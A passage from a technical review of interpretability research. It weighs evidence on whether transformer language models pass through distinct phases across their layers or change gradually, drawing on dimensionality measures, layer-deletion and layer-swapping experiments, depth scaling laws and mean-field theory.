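H(A_i) is the entropy of the attention weights at position i, and log i is the largest value it can take. The score is 0 if every token attends to a single position and 1 if every token attends equally to all the positions available to it.

Ouro, trained as a looped model from the start, showed roughly the same profile in each loop that ordinary Llama models show over their whole depth. Linear probes did best in the middle of a loop, and logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end. Ouro has no separate layers after the looped block, so the block must produce the final prediction. In later loops, logit-lens accuracy first fell and then recovered, which suggests that the block's early layers convert the state back out of its output form.

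When researchers converted a Llama model to looping, the layers before and after the loop kept the opening and closing phases, and only the middle phases repeated.

Some of this repetition is expected. Every loop uses the same weights, and Blayney and colleagues prove that a layer's attention pattern changes little when its input changes little. In three of the four models, each layer's output soon settled close to a fixed value. The converted Llama also inherited its phases from the original. Ouro is more informative because it developed a Llama-like sequence of phases within the block without starting from a trained Llama.

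The other two models limit how far the result generalises. Huginn-0125 didn't resemble any ordinary model the researchers knew of. It normalises the residual stream at every layer, which they think suppresses massive activations. Ablating the MLP that creates these activations in an ordinary model also changed that model's phases. Parcae resembled a control model of the same design that ran its layers only once, but both differed from older language models. Phases in attention therefore depend on architectural details that vary between transformers.

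Phases can also break down when a model runs more loops than it did in training. Ouro's mixing profile drifted in the extra loops. To isolate the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae-style models with at most 16 loops and directly set how much of the state carried over from one loop to the next. With a carry-over of 0.25, the mixing profile stayed almost the same for up to 128 loops. With a carry-over of 1, it drifted and the model's predictions got worse.

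### Counting directions inside the MLP

Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, recorded the values of the MLP neurons at each layer for about 100,000 tokens. These are the values that the MLP's second matrix turns into the vector added to the residual stream. Kim counted the principal components needed to reconstruct them with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, then divided by the number of neurons to make layers of different widths comparable. Despite the title, the measure is closer to effective rank than to a nearest-neighbour dimension.

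Across 58 models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the middle third of the layers had a higher average count than the outer thirds in 76% of cases. Most exceptions were small models or came from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, whose counts vary fairly little across layers. A randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91% of the available directions on average, and its count was no higher in the middle, so the higher count in the middle comes from training. The thirds were fixed in advance, which prevents choosing cuts to suit the result but also means the test can't show where a boundary lies.

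Kim compared different texts only on Qwen3-8B. The layer profiles of five English corpora correlated with each other at 0.953 to 0.990. The profile of Chinese web text correlated with the English ones at 0.941 to 0.993, nearly the same range. The lowest value came from pairing the Chinese text with HellaSwag, the benchmark of plausible continuations, and Kim attributes it to HellaSwag's unusual text rather than to the difference in language.

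These correlations may be higher than other models would give, because Qwen3-8B has an unusually uneven profile. The standard deviation across its layers was 0.192, compared with 0.105 in Llama 3 8B. If changing the corpus added the same amount of noise to both, an average correlation of 0.975 in Qwen would correspond to about 0.92 in Llama.

Chinese text also raised Qwen's whole curve by an average of 0.064. This would not move a boundary placed at a bend. But if the curve rises by 0.02 per layer, a boundary placed where the curve crosses a fixed height would move by about three layers. The overall level of other measures can also depend heavily on the texts. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), intrinsic dimension was similar across four sizes of GPT-2 but highest on OpenWebText, lower on WikiText and lowest on TinyStories, a collection of simple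 synthetic stories.

A pruning experiment suggests that the general shape is not enough for practical use. Kim narrowed the MLPs of Llama 3 8B to a fixed total width, then trained each smaller model to imitate the original. The average benchmark score was 61.7 when the width followed Llama's own profile across the layers and 60.9 when every layer had equal width. A profile borrowed from Qwen3-8B, which rises more in the middle, gave 60.5, about the same as Llama's profile turned upside down. Each score came from a single run and the differences were small, but they give a reason not to use one model's profile as a template for another.

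### Sentences that differ in structure

Corpora differ from each other in many ways. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a narrower comparison, between pairs of sentence types that differ in one kind of complexity. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B.

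They first ran 100-word WikiText sequences through each model and used TwoNN to estimate dimension from the last token. All six models had a peak in the middle layers, and three had another near the end. This extends Cheng and colleagues' earlier result to more models, longer texts and a different estimator. Llama, Mistral and OLMo 2 all had the middle peak, although Kim, using a different measure, found no excess in the middle layers of many models from those families. A middle phase that seems well established can therefore disappear when the measure, vectors and point cloud change.

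The first contrast was between coordination ("the blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting") and subordination ("the blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting"). With four clauses, the representations of the two types had similar dimensionality in the early layers. Those of subordinate sentences then became higher-dimensional than those of coordinate sentences, usually within the WikiText peak or just before it, but considerably earlier in Qwen. The difference was weaker with three clauses and slight or absent with two.

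The second compared "the politicians advised the potters that were waiting" with "the potters that the politicians advised were waiting". The latter is harder for people to process because another clause separates the subject from its verb. The harder structure had the higher dimension mainly before the peak. After the peak, the curves merged, and in four models their order reversed.

The third contrast was between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. In "the friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either person could have given birth, whereas "the boy of the mother who gave birth" has only one plausible reading. Ambiguous sentences tended to have a slightly higher dimension throughout the model, with no clear change at the peak.

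The layer at which a model begins to distinguish two inputs can depend on how the inputs differ. So a boundary found using general text doesn't mark where all linguistic processing changes.

Baroni and colleagues also deleted layers one at a time and checked whether the predicted next token stayed the same. In four models, deleting layers within the WikiText peak was especially disruptive for the coordinated and subordinate sentences, and generally more so for the subordinate ones. In Qwen, the disruption came from deleting layers just after the peak, and in Gemma it was stronger for coordination. The other two contrasts showed no such effect. These results are causal evidence that the peak layers matter for nested clauses in most of the models, but they do not show that these layers have a general role in handling complex sentences.

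Comparisons within a pair of these four-clause sets are fairly safe, because matched sentences end in the same word. Comparing their curves with the WikiText curve is riskier. Each four-clause sentence ends in one of 65 verbs, so a sample of 10,000 has about 150 sentences per verb. According to Osman and colleagues' formula, TwoNN then measures variation among sentences with the same final verb. The WikiText sequences end in many more words, so the WikiText estimate probably mixes this variation with differences between words.

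### Five accounts side by side

The table compares the main accounts of phases. Where researchers gave layer numbers, the table converts them to relative depth.

| Account | Models | Point cloud | Phases | Boundaries in relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages (Lad and colleagues) | 16, from five families, 12–48 layers | None for most evidence; last tokens for CKA | 4 | Early, with no exact figure; about 0.5; after about 0.85 |
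| Dimension peak (Cheng and colleagues) | 5, all with 32 layers | Last tokens, 10,000 texts | 1 marked, with layers on either side | About 0.2 and 0.6; in OPT, 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Mix-Compress-Refine (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues) | 6 main models, 410 million to 8 billion parameters | All tokens of one text, including the first | 3 | About 0.2 and 0.85 on average |
| Zigzag persistence (Gardinazzi and colleagues) | 4 main models, all with 32 layers | Last tokens, subsets of 500 texts | 4 | First two read from curves; last at 0.91–0.94 |
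| Readout subspace (Lombardo and colleagues) | 8, from Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 | None; uses the weights of trained lenses | 3 | 0.20 and 0.79 on average |

Merging the two middle phases in either the four-stage or the zigzag account leaves three phases, so much of the disagreement about the number of phases is about whether to divide the middle.

Four of the five accounts have a distinct final phase. The fifth marks only the main dimension peak, though Cheng and colleagues also saw a second peak near the end. The four accounts place the start of the final phase at different depths, from 0.79 to 0.94 of the way through the model, which gives a phase of two to seven layers in a 32-layer model. Layer deletions support a special role for the last layers, as we would expect, because the last hidden state has to suit the model's readout.

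Three accounts place the first boundary at a relative depth near 0.2, but this apparently closer agreement can disappear in individual models. Llama 3 8B appears in both the dimension-peak and Mix-Compress-Refine studies. Its dimension peak starts at around layer 6 or 7, a depth of about 0.2, while the massive activation that ends the Mix phase forms in layer 1, at about 0.03. The two boundaries therefore mark different events, and the similar averages come partly from combining different models. The damage from deleting the first layer is better evidence of a distinct beginning than the repeated figure of 0.2.

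The accounts disagree about whether there is a boundary in the middle layers, and where. The four-stage account puts one at about 0.5 of the model's depth, and the zigzag account describes a gradual change somewhere in the middle layers. The dimension peak ends at around 0.6 in most of the models where it was measured. Neither Mix-Compress-Refine nor the readout-subspace account has any boundary between about 0.2 and 0.79.

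These accounts may be compatible. The Compress phase continues while the first token's vector is far longer than the others, regardless of changes in the other tokens' content. The readout-subspace measure compares the directions that a lens corrects, and those could stay similar while the prediction changes.

Much of the evidence for a change near the midpoint depends on the unembedding matrix. This evidence includes the logit lens's narrowing predictions, the appearance of prediction neurons and the rise in multiple-choice accuracy that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw but did not count as a boundary. These results could all reflect one event, in which the answer takes a form that the final readout can use. Lad and colleagues' comparison of MLP outputs after swapping layers does not depend on the unembedding matrix. Repeating it on Llama 3 8B, which already appears in three rows of the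 table, would show whether its MLPs also change near the midpoint and whether that change coincides with the end of the dimension peak.

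## Deciding between phases and gradual change

The disputed boundary in the middle of the model may not exist. If most layers make similar small improvements to the same prediction, any boundary drawn there is arbitrary, like the ones a bend detector finds in a parabola, which curves gradually and has no distinct bend to mark a boundary.

### Small, even steps

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* makes the most quantitative case for similar layers. It measures how far each layer rotates the hidden state, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, the layers between the first and the last each rotated most states by roughly 26 degrees. Only 0.4% of tokens were exceptions, and their states stopped rotating early. The ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Massive activations could explain this, since a very long vector hardly turns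 when a layer adds a short one.

In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers rotated the state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Qwen2.5 models behaved similarly, but OPT models differed more. The last few layers of OPT models may share a special role.

The paper distinguishes three ways a model can use its depth. In compositional assembly, each layer builds a new level of abstraction on the one before. In procedural assembly, each layer takes a small step along one smooth path. In ensemble averaging, each layer produces its own noisy estimate of the whole change, and the errors partly cancel.

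If a model's ℓ layers work by averaging, each layer contributes an error of about 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, they add up to √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should fall as 1/ℓ. In a well-trained network that follows a smooth path, this part should fall faster, typically as 1/ℓ³.

To test this, the researchers fitted the following formula to 203 results from the Chinchilla family of models, where m is the width and D the amount of training data:

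L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L_0

The estimated depth exponent α_ℓ was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to 1 and far from 3. The estimate depends on separating the effect of depth from that of width, which is hard because the wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper.

The researchers accept that the middle layers may form groups with different functions, and that averaging may happen within each group. If every group grows in proportion to the model's depth, each group's share of the loss falls as 1/ℓ, and so does the total. The scaling law is therefore evidence against every layer doing a new kind of work, but it is compatible with a few long phases.

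They give an example of such groups in Pythia-12B, using the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted the input vectors for "Space Needle", restored one hidden state at a time from a normal run, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Two separate groups of layers stood out. They interpret the earlier group as retrieving information about the Space Needle and the later one as extracting the city. This is only one prompt, but it shows how groups of layers could have different functions even when the rotations are even.

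### An equal factor at every layer

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, made an earlier and stronger claim, that every layer improves the prediction by about the same factor. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression from the hidden state to the next token's number in the vocabulary. The prediction residual (PR) is the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained. Their law is

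PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) · PR_1

where ρ is a constant below 1 for each model. A plot of log PR against layer number should therefore be a straight line. Across models including GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Mamba, the correlations in their main results ranged from −0.983 to −0.997.

Correlations this strong do not rule out a boundary. If log PR fell twice as fast in the second half of a 32-layer model as in the first, the curve would bend sharply at the midpoint, but its correlation with layer number would still be −0.986, within the reported range.

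The total change can also be small. In GPT-1, ρ was about 0.993, so the unexplained variance fell by only about 7% over the model's 12 layers. Over such a narrow range, a decrease by an equal factor per layer is practically indistinguishable from a decrease by an equal amount per layer.

The regression is also an odd measure of prediction, because if the next token is number 500, an estimate of 501 counts as almost perfect even if token 501 is an unrelated word. Many tokenisers give lower numbers to more common tokens, so the regression may partly measure how well a state predicts the next token's frequency. He and Su found a regularity in many models, but it is weak evidence that every layer contributes equally to the model's actual predictions.

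### A change at mid-depth

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) concludes that deeper models mostly spread the same computation over more layers. However, its measurements include some of the best evidence for a boundary between phases in the middle of the model.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. The length of each layer's contribution, divided by the length of the residual stream, held fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped markedly near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The cosine similarity between each contribution and the stream was negative through much of the first half, which suggests that the layers were partly erasing the stream's contents. It turned positive around the middle, as if the layers had begun to strengthen those contents.

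They then skipped one layer for all tokens up to a chosen position and measured how the later layers' contributions changed at the tokens after that position. Skipping a layer in the first half affected later tokens much more than skipping one in the second half, which had barely any effect except for some layers near the top. The logit lens's predictions began to approach the final output at about the depth where this effect dropped.

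Some decline in a layer's effect on later tokens is unavoidable, because the layer can affect them only through attention in the layers above it, and fewer of those remain as depth increases. That alone should produce a gradual decline, so the sharper change suggests that the second half of the layers does little to prepare information for later tokens. The skipping experiment is also valuable because it doesn't use the unembedding matrix, on which much of the other evidence for a midpoint boundary depends. Its main limitation is the small, specialised sample. Each value is also the largest change over all positions and prompts, so a single unusual token could determine it.

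Their argument that the layers do the same kind of work rests partly on a comparison of two models. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, and the best matches were between layers at similar relative depths. This fits the idea that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, but the matches would also look like this if both models went through the same phases at similar relative depths.

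### Harder questions

If layers build on one another's results, a question with more steps should need more of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

The score did not rise with difficulty on the MATH problems or with the number of steps in questions from MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions. The test used 20 examples at each level. This result counts against the idea that the model solves later steps in later layers, but it would also fit a model that passes every question through the same phases at the same depths.

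Curth and colleagues found some adaptation to difficulty in tests using stories about families, where harder stories require combining more relationships. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1-8B and two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the answer became detectable with the logit lens several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and answered poorly.

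They also changed one relationship word in each story, such as "brother" to "father", and restored the original hidden state at one layer and position. If restoring the state at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer, information about that word has already moved elsewhere. In longer stories the information generally moved at an earlier layer, so the models used more of their depth to combine information across positions.

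The effect was clearer after the researchers trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. Answers to harder stories emerged in later layers than answers to easier ones, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models trained with only small updates to the attention weights kept both abilities, and under the lens their answers to easy and hard stories emerged at similar depths.

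The evidence for ordinary pretrained models is therefore limited, but it is enough to question whether a single boundary applies to all inputs. Curth and colleagues suggest that an earlier study by Yi Hu and colleagues missed the effect partly because it averaged over many answer tokens.

### Equal steps and averaged steps

Two layers could each rotate the hidden state by 26 degrees and reduce the prediction error by the same amount while doing different work. One might use attention to find a name earlier in the text, and the other might lower the scores of wrong candidates. Equal changes across layers are therefore weak evidence that the layers do similar work, and a bend in a curve is also weak evidence that the work differs.

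Averaging over tokens can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose each token's prediction switches from wrong to right at a single layer, and the switches are spread evenly over layers 8 to 24. Average accuracy then climbs steadily across those layers, by about six percentage points per layer. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports that the layer where the correct prediction appears under the logit lens varies between tokens. It is usually around the middle of the model, but some tokens are already predicted correctly in early layers.

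This reply is stronger against He and Su than against *Inverse Depth Scaling*, which also plots the rotations of individual tokens and finds them fairly even. It also makes phases harder to define. If every token changes abruptly at a different layer, the tokens share no boundary, and phases have to be defined separately for each token's path through the layers.

One could look for such phases by lining up each token's curve at its own transition before averaging. The measure used to locate the transition must differ from the one being tested, because lining up noisy curves at their largest jump would produce a jump in the average even if none of them had a real one.

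### An experiment to separate the two pictures

The two pictures make the same prediction for some measurements and different ones for others:

| Measurement | A few long phases | Gradual change throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Loss as models get deeper | Falls as 1/ℓ if every phase lengthens in proportion | Falls as 1/ℓ under averaging |
| Effect of a skipped layer on later tokens | Drops within a few layers, at a similar depth for different texts | Fades steadily |
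| Changes in a single token's state | Several independent measures change together | No shared point of change |
| Swapping two layers a fixed distance apart | Extra damage if they are on opposite sides of a boundary | Damage varies smoothly with depth |

The last row describes the most direct test. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, so a researcher can swap each pair in turn, without retraining, and measure the KL divergence from the intact model's output. Suppose the skipping experiment, run on a separate set of texts, has placed a boundary between layers 16 and 17. The researcher can then compare pairs that are four layers apart, such as 11 and 15, 14 and 18, and 18 and 22. If there is a boundary, swapping 14 and 18, which are on opposite sides of it, should do more damage than either of the other swaps. If change is gradual, the damage should follow a smooth trend across the three.

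Using all the pairs, one can fit a smooth function of the two layer numbers and check whether adding a penalty for crossing the boundary improves predictions on new texts. Moving the supposed boundary to other layers provides a control. If a boundary after layer 12 improves predictions just as much, the data don't support one after layer 16. The experiment would test the contested part of the middle without relying on a lens, but it would not show what the layers on each side do, and a transition spread over six or eight layers might give an unclear result.

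### Theories that divide the depth

*A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) derives three phases mathematically. It treats tokens as particles moving on a sphere and depth as continuous time. Its idealised transformer has no causal mask or MLPs and uses the same weights in every layer. A parameter β controls how strongly attention concentrates on the best-matching tokens. The theory requires both β and the number of tokens to grow without limit, with β growing slowly enough.

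In the alignment phase, the tokens move almost independently and collapse towards a smaller subspace that depends on the attention matrices. The length of this phase doesn't grow with β. The heat phase lasts for a time proportional to β. Depending on the weights, the tokens then either spread out within the subspace or gather into clusters. If they form clusters, a pairing phase follows, in which the clusters merge one after another, typically the closest pair first, until only one remains. This phase lasts for a time of order e^(cβ), where c depends on the distances between clusters. The results for the heat and pairing phases need stronger assumptions about the weights.

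With β = 10 and c = 1, the three timescales would have a ratio of about 1 to 10 to 22,000. A model with a few dozen layers might therefore never complete the last phase, and the theory does not predict boundaries at fixed relative depths.

The theory is still useful here because all its layers are identical. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes how, in the limit of large β and after rescaling time, a quantity called energy stays level for long stretches and jumps whenever two clusters merge. Hidden states can therefore pass through abrupt phases even when every layer has the same function.

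Trained models don't seem to follow this path to a single cluster. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many directions a document's tokens vary in, using a count similar to effective rank. In eight trained models, the count changed little with depth and settled at about 117 in the second half of the layers. It had no deep valley in the middle layers after the first few tokens and any others with unusually long vectors were removed. This supports the suspicion that such tokens cause much of the valley in effective rank.

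Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, offers a reason for layers to do different work. Parley trained small GPT-2-style models to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar, given all the earlier tokens. The grammar has three levels of rules, and each symbol expands into two or three symbols at the next level. A single type of sentence structure allows about 10^16 sentences, so the models can't succeed by memorising them.

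The inside-outside algorithm is the best possible method for this task. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass runs second because it needs these results. It works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out readings that looked possible locally.

Probes showed a similar organisation developing during training. At first the model used only the last few tokens and its first few layers. Later, the middle layers represented the most abstract symbols, and the second half of the model refined the prediction. This resembles the change at mid-depth in Llama. However, Parley derives the levels of the loss during training from the grammar, whereas the division across layers was observed with probes. The setting is also limited to one artificial grammar with strict levels,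 sentences of at most 27 tokens, and training only on the last token. A computation that goes up and then down the levels of a grammar should also have a turning point, but it need not be abrupt.

### Phase transitions in the physical sense

A few researchers make the stronger claim that a model undergoes a phase transition like those in physics. Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, propose that large models have a critical point at a relative depth of about 0.42. Their main measure, object integrity, describes how unevenly a hidden state's size is distributed over its d coordinates:

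Ω(h) = 1 − ‖h‖_1 / (√d · ‖h‖_2)

‖h‖_1 is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, and ‖h‖_2 is the vector's Euclidean length. Ω is 0 when all coordinates have the same absolute value and close to 1 when one coordinate dominates.

In a 30-billion-parameter model, Ω jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20. In an 11-billion-parameter model, it rose from about 0.63 to 0.81, and in the small models it stayed below 0.75. Alpay and Kilictas interpret the jump as the point where diffuse representations become stable, object-like units.

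A massive activation could produce the same jump. Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, and all but one are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the remaining coordinate grows from 160 to 600 and nothing else changes, Ω rises from 0.69 to 0.90. Alpay and Kilictas describe no check for this. They also define the critical depth as the place where the average of Ω changes most between neighbouring layers, so every curve that isn't perfectly straight has a critical depth.

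A physical transition should become sharper as the system grows. In a small magnet, magnetisation disappears over a range of temperatures, and in larger magnets the range narrows. Alpay and Kilictas write down the corresponding formula for models of size N, where m is the average of Ω and γ is relative depth:

m(γ; N) ≈ N^(−β/ν) · F((γ − γ_c) · N^(1/ν))

In this formula, β and ν are constants to be estimated, and β is unrelated to the attention parameter above. The width of the transition should shrink as N^(−1/ν), and with the right constants, the curves for all model sizes should fall on a single curve F. They present this as a hypothesis and don't estimate the constants or test the fit. The jump is higher in their larger models, but that doesn't show that it is narrower. The models also come from different families and were trained differently.

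Even a narrower jump would need careful interpretation, because a change that always takes the same number of layers looks sharper in a deeper model when plotted against relative depth. Lombardo and colleagues' first and last phases would look sharper for this reason, even without any collective behaviour. A convincing test would use one model family trained in the same way at many sizes, plot the change against both layer number and relative depth, and check whether several measures give the same critical point.

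Song and colleagues report a transition over training steps. They describe each document's state at a layer by the number of directions in which its tokens vary and by how far their average lies from other documents. Trained models occupy a small region of the plot of these two measures, while most of the 156 untrained networks drift away from it. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of deep-layer states inside the region rose from almost zero to a large majority between training steps 256 and 512. The analysis included no checkpoints between these two, so the change could have been gradual over those 256 steps.

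Trained models typically enter the region about a tenth of the way through their layers and stay there. Song and colleagues expect the zone where trained and untrained networks overlap to narrow in deeper models, but they don't show that it does. A physical phase transition across layers would have to become sharper as model size increases, and none of the studies described here demonstrates this.
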